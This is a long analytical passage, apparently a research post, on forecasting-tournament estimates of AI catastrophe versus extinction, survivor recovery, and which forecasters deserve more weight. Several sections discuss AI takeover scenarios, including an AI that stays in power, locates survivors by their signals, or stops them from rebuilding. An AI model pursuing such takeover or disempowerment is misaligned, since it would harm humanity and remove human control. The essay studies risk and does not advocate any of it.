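| An AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
| An AI causes it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| People use AI to cause it | 0.5% | 0.03% | 17 |

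The sceptics thought that people misusing AI were the most likely of the three to cause extinction, while the worried group thought they were the least likely. The groups were much closer on misuse that caused a major loss of population without extinction, with medians within a factor of ten of each other. So the largest disagreement was about AI systems that act on their own, which are also the ones that could go on killing after the first disaster.

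The share of AI catastrophes that are extinctions also depends on the rule for deciding what AI has caused. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, and attributed a disaster to AI if it would not have happened without advances in AI since 2022. Blake expected AI to be so widespread that almost any disaster of that size, except an asteroid strike, would probably count. Such a broad rule includes many wars and epidemics that leave survivors, which lowers the share.

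Blake gave a 1.5% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity by 2100, and about a 0.2% chance of an existential catastrophe. Dividing the second forecast by the first gives about a 13% chance that an AI disaster that killed 60% of humanity would also be an existential catastrophe. Both forecasts come from one person, so this calculation avoids the problem with dividing group medians.

### How the mix of routes changes the result

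If AI catastrophes consist of takeovers and everything else, then

P(extinction | catastrophe) = *w* × *t* + (1 − *w*) × *p*

where *w* is the share of AI catastrophes that are takeovers, *t* is the chance that such a takeover kills everyone, and *p* is the chance that any other AI catastrophe does. The argument about remote communities is mainly about *t*, but the tournament's medians reflect all three numbers.

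The superforecasters' medians imply that about 2% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, so 2% is a reasonable example for *p*. For that value, the table gives the share of takeovers needed to match the conditional probabilities implied by the tournament's medians for 2100, which were 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the AI experts.

| Chance that a takeover kills everyone | Takeovers as a share of AI catastrophes, superforecasters | AI experts |
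|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16% | 23% |
| 50% | 33% | 48% |
| 25% | 69% | 100% |

A superforecaster who thinks remote communities would never survive an AI takeover could give the same catastrophe and extinction forecasts as one who thinks they would survive three times out of four. The first would have to expect most AI catastrophes to be wars, accidents and misuse, while the second would have to expect most to be takeovers.

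The mix of takeovers and other AI catastrophes can also change over time. For 2050, the superforecasters' medians imply a 4% conditional probability of extinction. If a takeover always killed everyone, takeovers would make up only about 2% of the AI catastrophes they forecast by 2050, compared with 16% by 2100. The conditional probability could therefore rise even if nobody thought remote communities were becoming easier to reach.

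In the later project, the worried group's median forecasts were 32% for AI killing more than 60% of humanity and 20% for an existential catastrophe. The sceptics' medians were 1% and 0.12%. Dividing the second forecast by the first implies a 63% chance for the worried group, and 12% for the sceptics, that if AI killed more than 60% of humanity, the result would be an existential catastrophe. These figures cannot be compared directly with the tournament's, because the lower threshold is 60% instead of 10%, and an existential catastrophe included some collapses lasting a million years as well as extinction.

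The worried group's forecast for an existential catastrophe was 167 times the sceptics'. That factor is the product of a 32-fold difference in the probability that AI would kill 60% of humanity and a fivefold difference in the probability of an existential catastrophe if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the groups disagreed about more than whether a very small number of people would survive. The two factors support this conclusion, since most of the gap would remain if the groups agreed about survivors. However, the Institute had chosen the sceptics for their low extinction forecasts, which would tend to select people who thought survivors likely. The fivefold difference may therefore be larger than the one between typical superforecasters and AI experts.

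### How people would respond to a first disaster

An AI catastrophe that leaves survivors may make later extinction more or less likely. If AI killed hundreds of millions of people, governments might shut down every powerful AI system. But they might be too damaged to do so, or they might keep building AI to fight the war that followed.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) found that the response to large-scale deaths caused by AI mattered a great deal to sceptical forecasters. They asked eight of them, seven of whom were official superforecasters, how various events would change their forecasts of AI reducing the population below 5,000 by 2100. The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. It scored an average of 6.3% of the maximum possible for any question, compared with 0.28% for the best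 of the popular questions from forecasting websites.

lbiii (2024), in *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, put the extinction question to Metaculus users. The 76 who answered gave it a 2% chance. On a related question, 34 users gave an 80% chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050.

In the later project, Rosenberg and colleagues asked how forecasts would change if AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. Eight of the 11 sceptics would become more worried about an existential catastrophe. Of the seven worried participants who answered, three would become more worried and four less. Their forecasts after such events ranged from 6% to 90%. One possible reason for becoming less worried is that the deaths would force governments to act while AI was still weak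 enough to control.

The worried participants' answers also varied with how long they had to consider the question. With about ten minutes, they treated the two events as one of the most alarming signs on the list. After about an hour, the median participant treated them as mildly reassuring. People who had thought about AI risk for years could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether smaller disasters make extinction more likely.

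### Forecasts that assume AGI

Assuming AGI arrives would remove some of the uncertainty about which kinds of disaster are possible. In the survey after the tournament, when forecasters assumed AGI by 2070, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. The survey question did not require AI to be the cause and did not mention the 5,000 threshold.

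If each group's medians are treated as one person's beliefs about the same event, they imply that the chance of AGI by 2070 is at most 22.5% for the superforecasters and 33% for the experts. This is because the chance of extinction cannot be lower than the chance of AGI by 2070 multiplied by the chance of extinction given AGI. A commenter on Hadshar's post thought it strange that the participants could expect AGI to take so long. Their actual expectations may have been different, because the questions were not identical and the medians may come from different people.

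The published conditional forecasts are all for extinction, and none gives the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity if AGI arrives by 2070, so nobody can calculate how the ratio would change. The possible answers vary widely, and the table shows two of them. Both use the tournament's catastrophe medians for the full groups, because Hadshar does not report catastrophe medians for the people who answered the survey.

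| If AGI arrives by 2070 | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Implied chance that it is an extinction | AI experts: catastrophe | Implied chance that it is an extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe rises by the same factor as extinction | 9.5% | 11% | 36% | 17% |
| Catastrophe stays the same | 2.13% | 47% | 12% | 50% |

In the first row, AGI makes AI disasters of every size more likely, and most still leave survivors. In the second row, AGI makes disasters no more common but much more likely to kill everyone. A superforecaster would give answers like those in the first row if they believed that remote communities would usually survive even an AGI, and closer to the second if they thought those communities were safe only from weaker systems.

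## Survival, recovery and loss of control

If AI kills most of humanity but misses a few remote communities, humanity has escaped extinction. Those communities might rebuild over several centuries, or they might stay small and poor forever. The tournament's two questions treat both futures alike. Subtracting the extinction median from the catastrophe median gives a rough probability that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 but leaves at least 5,000 people alive: 1.75% for the superforecasters and 9% for the AI experts. That probability covers four outcomes:

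- The survivors recover. They return to a large population and an advanced civilisation, and still decide their own future.
- The survivors live on but never recover, for example as scattered farming villages.
- The survivors live under the control of AI, in comfort or in misery.
- The survivors dwindle, and the last of them die after 2100.

The smallest disaster that counts as a catastrophe would leave 7.2 billion people alive, about as many as in 2013, so there would be little to recover from. But humanity would also count as having survived if only 6,000 people were left.

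A high catastrophe-to-extinction ratio therefore means that forecasters were confident at least 5,000 people would still be alive in 2100 after a catastrophe. Recovery would be easier with more survivors, but the ratio does not show how many there would be, because very different severity distributions fit the same two forecasts.

### Same answers, opposite futures

Two invented forecasters, Lena and Omar, both put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% and the chance of AI extinction at 0.4%. Both have a catastrophe-to-extinction ratio of 5, so both think an AI catastrophe has an 80% chance of leaving survivors.

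| Outcome of an AI catastrophe | Lena | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors recover | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Survivors never recover | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Survivors live under AI control | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| Survivors die out after 2100 | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| **All catastrophes** | **2%** | **2%** |

Lena gives any survivors a 94% chance of recovering, and Omar gives them 6%. Lena might be thinking of wars and accidents, after which governments shut down the dangerous systems. Omar might be thinking of an AI that takes over and has no reason to kill everyone. If every outcome except recovery counts as a permanent loss, Lena puts the chance of one at 0.5% and Omar at 1.9%.

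Nora puts catastrophe at 2% and extinction at 1.8%, a ratio of only 1.1. Nora expects any survivors to recover, so the chance of a permanent loss is therefore also 1.8%, slightly lower than Omar's. A forecaster with a high ratio can thus be more pessimistic about humanity's long-run future than one with a low ratio.

Whether survivors would recover matters most to people who care about future generations. The introduction to *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, an 80,000 Hours interview about recovery from collapse, cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that extinction would be a much greater tragedy than the deaths of even 99% of people, because it would also mean the loss of all future generations. The difference is smaller if the remaining 1% never recover, because most of the people who might have lived later are then lost as well.

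### How few people would be enough

The minimum viable population is the smallest number of people with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez puts it at 100 to 1,000 people, given a reasonable balance of the sexes. The tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000 is 5 to 50 times as high. If AI left 3,000 people alive and their descendants repopulated the planet, the tournament would still count the event as extinction.

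Harmful recessive genes do more damage in a smaller population, so falling below the minimum makes extinction more likely but not certain. Rodriguez gives the example of the world's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews, who descend from about 350 people living 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several genetic diseases, but their numbers have grown by an average of about 1.5% a year.

At that rate, 5,000 people would become 8 billion in roughly a thousand years. The comparison is optimistic, because those 350 people lived among millions of others they could trade with. If a catastrophe happened in 2080, the survivors would barely have begun to rebuild their numbers by 2100, so no one could learn much about recovery by then.

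Hunger, disease and bad weather could threaten even a population with enough genetic diversity. Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even before allowing for ruined infrastructure or a changed climate. Both figures are above the tournament's threshold of 5,000. If a disaster in 2099 left 8,000 people, it would count as survival in the tournament, although by Rodriguez's estimate those people would probably die out. The threshold is therefore a low estimate of how many people humanity needs in practice, though a high estimate of the genetic minimum.

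### Why collapse might not lead to extinction

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Rodriguez considers three disasters that might cause civilisation to collapse. Collapse here means that almost all of the world's industrial food, water and power systems, along with transport, telecommunications and government, fail for more than six months.

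| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, severe climate change such as a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

One sentence in the post calls extinction "fairly likely" in the last case, but this must be a slip, because the summary and the final judgement both call it fairly unlikely.

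Rodriguez expects shops, food stocks and fresh water to keep many people alive for one to ten years after the milder disasters. The supplies might last longer after the worst one, because fewer people would share them. In that time, survivors could learn to farm, fish and hunt. Between one and two billion people probably live by subsistence farming already. After a nuclear winter, survivors would have to manage without traditional agriculture for ten years at most.

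The survivors would also live in many separate groups, so a drought that destroyed one of them would spare others. If each of *n* groups has the same chance *q* of dying out, independently of the rest, then

P(extinction) = *q*^*n*

If 800 groups of 1,000 people each have a 99% chance of failing, the chance that they all fail and humanity goes extinct is one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000, the same failure rate gives a 45% chance of extinction. Rodriguez thinks 90% is the highest plausible failure rate for groups of that size. At that rate, the chance of extinction is about one in 5,000.

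Toby Ord reaches similar conclusions about some hazards. He considers natural pandemics very unlikely to be a primary cause of extinction and the direct risk from climate change very low, according to *Extinction of the human species*, a research review by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025). ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think nuclear war is also unlikely to cause extinction directly. Ord is much more worried about engineered pathogens, and puts the risk at one in 30 over the coming century. The review presents that figure as a chance of extinction, but Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, which also includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

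### Objections to the optimistic view

Rodriguez calls the analysis a first step, and parts of it rest on little evidence. The section on natural shocks after the worst disaster took about an hour and drew on a data website and interviews with experts.

Some historical cases also suggest that people can die where others live comfortably. More than 100 members of the Franklin Expedition, stranded in the Arctic, died slowly because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. Lost European expeditions in Australia and Florida failed for similar reasons in places with much more food. City dwellers might do no better after a collapse. Rodriguez replies that subsistence farmers already have the necessary skills, and expects at least 10% of them to keep the land and supplies they need.

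Small groups might also have to find one another to stay above the minimum viable population. Rodriguez calculates that if 800,000 survivors lived in bands of ten, spread evenly over the world's land, each band would have to cross an area the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. The calculation leaves out mountains and oceans and assumes that the bands want to meet. Fear of infection or violence could keep them apart for years, though Rodriguez doubts that thousands of groups would all avoid each other for a generation.

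ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins point out that one disaster can trigger another. A nuclear war, for example, would leave people much less able to deal with other threats. This weakens the argument from humanity's long survival. The review cites an estimate, based on the survival of the genus *Homo*, that the chance of extinction from natural hazards is below one in 870,000 a year, along with a warning that the estimate does not allow for the fragility of modern civilisation.

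Rodriguez's conclusion is also about survival more than recovery. The post covers extinction within about a generation, and leaves out later catastrophes, centuries of stagnation and permanent dystopia. A reader could accept its whole argument and still expect the survivors never to rebuild industry and to die out in a later disaster.

### Survivors of an AI that is still active

These arguments were mostly developed for nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid strikes. They apply just as well to a catastrophe in which AI is only the trigger, such as a nuclear war started by a faulty military AI system. They also apply if people manage to shut the AI down afterwards. They are much weaker if an AI takes over and stays in power.

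An AI that operates worldwide is a danger that every group of survivors shares. Suppose it has a chance *c* of killing all of them, and that otherwise each group has an independent chance *q* of failing. Then

P(extinction) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*^*n*

For 800 groups that each had a 99% chance of failing, the chance of extinction was one in 3,000. If *c* is 10%, the chance of extinction rises to about 10%, and dividing the survivors into more groups would not bring it below 10%.

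Time also helps survivors less after an AI catastrophe. The survivors of a nuclear winter can expect the climate to improve, but people who share a planet with a powerful AI may face the same danger every year. If the AI has a 1% chance each year of wiping them out, deliberately or as a side effect of its projects, they have a 37% chance of surviving a century and a 0.7% chance of surviving five centuries. If the catastrophe happened late in this century, most of these extinctions would come too late to count toward the tournament's extinction question.

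Rodriguez expects scattered groups of survivors to make contact by lighting fires on high ground or repairing radios, but a hostile AI could use the same signals to locate them.

Recovery might be harder than survival. Even if an AI ignored remote villagers because they posed no threat, they would be safe only while they remained harmless. If their descendants rebuilt armies, power stations and computer factories, they could threaten the AI or build a rival to it, and an AI that had ignored them for centuries might then stop them. The argument that remote communities would survive therefore gives little reason to expect them to recover, unless the AI had left Earth or cared about human welfare.

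### Why the tournament did not ask about control

A reader of Hadshar's post similarly wondered, after reading the arguments about remote survivors, what the forecasters would have said about existential risk, including permanent disempowerment, instead of extinction. The reader also asked why a tournament named after existential risk had left it out, and suggested that extinction and catastrophe might have been easier to define. Hadshar had not been there when the Institute set the questions, but guessed that the reader was right.

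A forecast of existential risk from AI could be higher than the forecasts for both extinction and catastrophe. AI systems might gain legal rights, compete peacefully in the economy and end up with most of the world's wealth and power without killing anyone. This would not count as a disaster under either of the tournament's questions, even if humans never regained control. The superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe is therefore not an upper limit on the chance they would have given to permanent disempowerment.

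The Institute's 2023 follow-up project with sceptics and worried participants covered some of the missing outcomes. Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" beginning before 2100. In such a collapse, for at least a million years, either world output would stay below $1 trillion a year, about 1% of its 2022 level, or the population would stay below one million.

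This definition covers outcomes in which many people survive but never recover, or in which humanity dies out after 2100 following a collapse this century. One sceptic raised their forecast after realising that a disaster before 2100 would count if it led to extinction in 2120 or 2220. They later lowered it after working out that output that low would mean at least 85% of the population had died.

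The definition excludes outcomes in which people live under AI control in a rich economy. One reader of the results thought it covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes expected from an AI takeover, because the economy would probably grow enormously and the AI would probably keep some people alive. Josh Rosenberg replied in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* that the team had considered various definitions and chosen this one with the agreement of some key people on the worried side. The team had first wanted something closer to Ord's definition, but could not find satisfactory criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia or the loss of humanity's potential.

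### What the 2023 participants expected

The debate changed the forecasts only slightly. The sceptics' median probability of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the worried group spent a median of 31 hours.

The most pessimistic participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55%, at least partly because they now gave more weight to a takeover that does not immediately cause extinction. They tentatively put the probability of such a takeover at 10%. The AI might need time to use up the Earth's resources, for example, or might preserve humans to trade with distant aliens.

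At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider range of outcomes by 2100. They measured well-being by people's average rating of their own lives, from 0 to 10, in the median country, which in 2020–2022 was Bolivia, at 5.7. "Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms humans at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The table shows the median forecasts, with the three routes to extinction added together.

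| Outcome by 2100 | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 15.5% | 0.06% |
| AI more than halves the population, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly because of AI without human intent | 1% | 2.5% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being from 4 to 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |
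| Powerful AI developed but not widely used | 4% | 20.4% |
| Powerful AI not developed | 12% | 10% |

If AI kills more than half of humanity, the worried group's medians imply roughly a 76% chance that nobody survives, while the sceptics' medians imply about 6%.

The sceptics also thought AI was much more likely to make people miserable than to kill them. Their medians for the two outcomes with well-being below 4 add up to 6.5%, while those for extinction and the halving of the population add up to about 1%. The survey gave a worldwide surveillance state as one example of misuse. The original tournament would have counted such a regime as a catastrophe only if it also killed a tenth of humanity within five years.

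Rosenberg and colleagues then asked when any of the harms in the first four rows might happen over the next thousand years.

| When one of these harms happens | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Subtracting the medians in the last row from 100% gives the Institute's headline figures for the chance of severe harm, which are 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics' medians for the three separate periods add up to almost 40%, but they need not sum to the 30% total.

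The sceptics' 30% and the worried group's 40% are close, but the groups disagreed about the timing and type of harm. The worried group put most of the risk before 2100 and thought extinction the most likely of these harms. The sceptics put most of it after 2100 and, for this century at least, expected mainly misery without mass death. Some of the harms could be temporary, since a population can grow back after falling by half and well-being can improve, so the sceptics' 30% is not a forecast that humanity will permanently lose its future. They gave extinction by 2100 a very low probability but still thought it fairly likely that AI would eventually do severe harm and leave survivors.

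None of these questions separated recovery from lasting collapse. In one of the futures that the sceptics thought more likely than extinction, AI brings down civilisation through mass deaths, war or economic disaster, but humanity recovers and then either controls AI or doesn't develop it again. Rosenberg and colleagues do not give a probability for this outcome.

### When AI might take control

The survey also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median answers were 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

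The sceptics' date is surprisingly late, considering that they gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. They thought many important tasks might still need people, and that AI would take longer to develop physical abilities than intellectual ones. They also thought people might decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive.

The worried group expected AI to take control within about two decades, but its median forecasts were also 38% for very high well-being by 2100 and 60% for avoiding all the listed harms for a thousand years. Unless these medians come from different people, some participants must have thought humans could live well with AI in charge. Some said they did not necessarily consider AI's displacement of humans a bad outcome.

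This makes it hard to write a forecasting question about disempowerment. The Institute acknowledges that its definition of an AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. The reader who thought its definition of existential catastrophe was too narrow suggested asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. With that question, forecasters could report a loss of control even if the population were large and prosperous, but they would still have to say separately whether they expected people to live well.

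## How much weight each group's forecasts deserve

A reader who is unsure whether to trust the superforecasters or the AI experts can take a weighted average of their forecasts. If *w* is the weight on the experts, the tournament's medians for 2100 give

P(catastrophe) = *w* × 12% + (1 − *w*) × 2.13%

P(extinction) = *w* × 3% + (1 − *w*) × 0.38%

| Weight on the experts | Catastrophe | Extinction | Implied chance that a catastrophe is an extinction |
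|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1% | 0.38% | 18% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 0.64% | 21% |
| 25% | 4.6% | 1.0% | 23% |
| 50% | 7.1% | 1.7% | 24% |
| 100% | 12% | 3% | 25% |

Moving all the weight from the superforecasters to the experts raises the chance of an AI catastrophe by a factor of more than five, but it hardly changes the chance that a catastrophe, if it happened, would cause extinction. Even a little weight on the experts brings that second figure closer to theirs, because their catastrophe forecast is so much higher. At a weight of 10%, the experts' forecast accounts for 1.2 of the 3.1 percentage points of catastrophe risk.

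The weight given to the experts matters more for 2050 than for 2100. The superforecasters' medians alone imply a 4% chance that an AI catastrophe by 2050 would be an extinction. Giving the experts a weight of 10% raises this to 12%, and weighting the two groups equally raises it to 20%.

### The best predictors of other people's answers

The ratio for 2100 changes much more if one gives most weight to the participants with the highest reciprocal scores, who most accurately predicted the two groups' answers. Hadshar gives medians for the top fifth of each group.

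| Top fifth by reciprocal score | By the end of | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (16 people) | 2030 | 0.001% | 0.0001% | 10 |
| | 2050 | 0.46% | 0.002% | 230 |
| | 2100 | 1.82% | 0.088% | 21 |
| AI experts (5 people) | 2030 | 0.03% | 0.0003% | 100 |
| | 2050 | 0.5% | 0.08% | 6 |
| | 2100 | 3% | 0.24% | 12.5 |

For 2100, the median catastrophe forecast was 5.6 times the median extinction forecast among all superforecasters and 4 times among all experts. The superforecasters with the highest reciprocal scores were close to the other superforecasters on catastrophe, but their median for extinction was less than a quarter of the full group's. The top-scoring experts had lower medians than the full expert group, by a factor of 4 for catastrophe and 12.5 for extinction. If a high reciprocal score is a sign of good judgement, the true ratio of catastrophe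 risk to extinction risk is probably several times higher than the full groups' ratios.

Hadshar notes that people with high reciprocal scores also tend to be accurate on short-range questions. This is some evidence that the scores indicate forecasting skill, but nobody knows whether the link extends to forecasts for 2100.

The main reply is that superforecasters know one another. They had higher reciprocal scores than the experts because they were better at predicting superforecasters' forecasts, while both groups predicted experts' forecasts about equally well. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. A member could therefore score well by knowing colleagues' opinions, without knowing much about AI.

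That reply explains why superforecasters outscored experts, but not why the less worried people in each group outscored the more worried ones. This may be because people assume others think as they do. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. Suppose one participant puts AI extinction at 10% and guesses that the superforecasters will say 3%, while another puts it at 0.3% and guesses 0.5%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, so the second participant scores better, even if 10% is the right probability.

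On the other hand, participants had months to read one another's arguments, so someone who still misjudged what others believed may also have misjudged other evidence. The score is therefore some evidence of good judgement, but it favours people whose own opinions are near the middle.

The samples are also tiny. If the five experts were a random sample of a larger population, the range from their lowest answer to their highest would contain its median with a probability of 1 − 2 × (1/2)^5, or about 94%, so even their whole range is too narrow for a conventional 95% confidence interval. The experts' ratio of 12.5 should carry very little weight, and the superforecasters' ratio of 21 only somewhat more.

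### How the two groups did on AI progress

Some of the tournament's shorter-run questions have known answers, which allow a more direct test of forecasting accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Four outcomes concerned AI's abilities. Three were scores on the standard tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

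The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability that each group had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** | **2.5** |

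Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off each time. The same general advance in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so they are closer to a single observation, which would favour the experts' view of AI progress by something like two or four to one. Multiplying the figures in the last column gives about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the four outcomes were independent.

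Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were closer to the truth only in AI. Their success there may come partly from a habit of expecting rapid change in their own subject, since AI did change rapidly.

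The Institute also divided participants into four groups by their short-run accuracy and compared their views on the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and long-run risk forecasts were all close to zero. This is a problem for the argument from reciprocal scores, because if those scores identified the best forecasters, and the best forecasters were less worried, the people who did best on real outcomes should also have been less worried. The test is weak because it had only 38 questions, and it supports neither side.

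Individual forecasters also did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, which simple rules predict well. An AI catastrophe would be unprecedented, so success on these questions is a poor guide to who can foresee one.

A sharper test of the two groups' views on AI comes in 2030. One tournament question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book about superintelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but will hardly favour either group if he doesn't, because both thought he was unlikely to.

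### Forecasts since the tournament

Forecasters kept underestimating AI progress after 2022. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with the forecasts of several groups, including Todd's own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

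In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

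But most forecasters also expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right. An AI catastrophe would require AI to have enormous effects on the physical world, which high test scores do not guarantee. The superforecasters may have underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve and still have been right to expect a long delay before AI changes the world.

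### Why faster progress matters more for catastrophe

Suppose that AI has to reach some level of ability before it can kill a tenth of humanity, and call the event that it does so by 2100 *A*. Then

P(catastrophe) = P(*A*) × P(catastrophe | *A*)

P(extinction) = P(*A*) × P(extinction | *A*)

Dividing the probability of catastrophe by the probability of extinction cancels P(*A*). If the superforecasters put P(*A*) at half its proper value, their forecasts should have been 4.3% for catastrophe and 0.76% for extinction, but the ratio would still be 5.6.

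Evidence about the speed of AI progress bears mostly on the probability of an AI catastrophe. It has little bearing on whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction, which depends on questions such as whether an AI would pursue people in the Sahara, or whether a war started by a faulty military system would spare the Southern Hemisphere. A superforecaster could therefore accept that AI is advancing much faster than expected, raise their catastrophe forecast severalfold, and still think that about a fifth of AI catastrophes would cause extinction.

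Some of the tournament's teams thought extinction would require a more capable AI than catastrophe would. If so, faster progress would make that AI more likely to arrive in time, and would raise the risk of extinction by a larger factor than the risk of catastrophe. The two increases would then not cancel, and the ratio of catastrophe risk to extinction risk would fall. The effect would be strongest for earlier dates. If AI reached by 2050 the level the superforecasters had expected by 2100, their implied probability of extinction given a catastrophe by 2050 might rise from 4% towards 18%.

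The resolved questions are a good reason to move towards the experts' forecasts of AI catastrophe. They are a weaker reason to move towards the experts' estimate of how likely a catastrophe by 2050 would be to end in extinction. For a catastrophe by 2100, the two groups' estimates of that likelihood were already close, so moving towards the experts would change little.

### Doubts about who took part

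Critics questioned both samples. One suggested that busy specialists were less natural recruits for a forecasting tournament than superforecasters, and that about half the experts dropped out. Those who stayed may have been unusually open to unconventional ideas, such as AI killing everyone. If so, the experts' medians partly reflect the personality of people who join such projects. This could have raised their forecasts for both catastrophe and extinction without much changing the ratio between them.

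Hadshar acknowledges that there is limited evidence that the superforecasters' skill at short-run political and economic questions extends to technical subjects like AI, distant dates or unprecedented events. Another critic observed that some forecasters with excellent records, including the Metaculus community and a team called Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the tournament's superforecasters. The critic conceded that these were a handful of cases from overlapping social circles. Still, they suggest that forecasting skill does not by itself lead to low estimates of AI risk.

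Karger and colleagues suggest that both groups may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and done so more freely when the date that could prove them wrong was further away. This would help explain why four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts, which would be strange if participants had been carefully updating on each other's evidence. Consistent with this explanation, the strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. One participant thought that experts tended to overrate the risk and superforecasters to underrate it, and that team loyalty had made both more stubborn.

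The ratio of catastrophe to extinction forecasts may also depend on how the questions were worded. When the Institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, their estimates were about six orders of magnitude lower than when it asked for percentages. A member of the Institute's staff thought the wording probably affected tournament participants less, because they were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. The size of any effect on them remains uncertain, but even a small one could matter. If asking for odds had cut the superforecasters' extinction forecast by a factor of three and left their catastrophe forecast unchanged, their ratio would have been 17 instead of 5.6.

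The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research, released two of the tournament's working paper, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (July 2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (August 2024). It later used an AI model to compare the working paper with the 2025 journal article. According to that comparison, some changes may have been responses to the reviewers, but the article did not adopt several larger suggestions, including more statistical inference, which for the ratio would mean a confidence interval around each group's result.

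### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). A reader's summary in its *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Institute asked LEAP participants about a catastrophe with the same threshold as the tournament's.

In September 2026, the Institute also put the catastrophe question to an ensemble of AI models, which it calls the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). The table shows both sets of results beside the tournament's.

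| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
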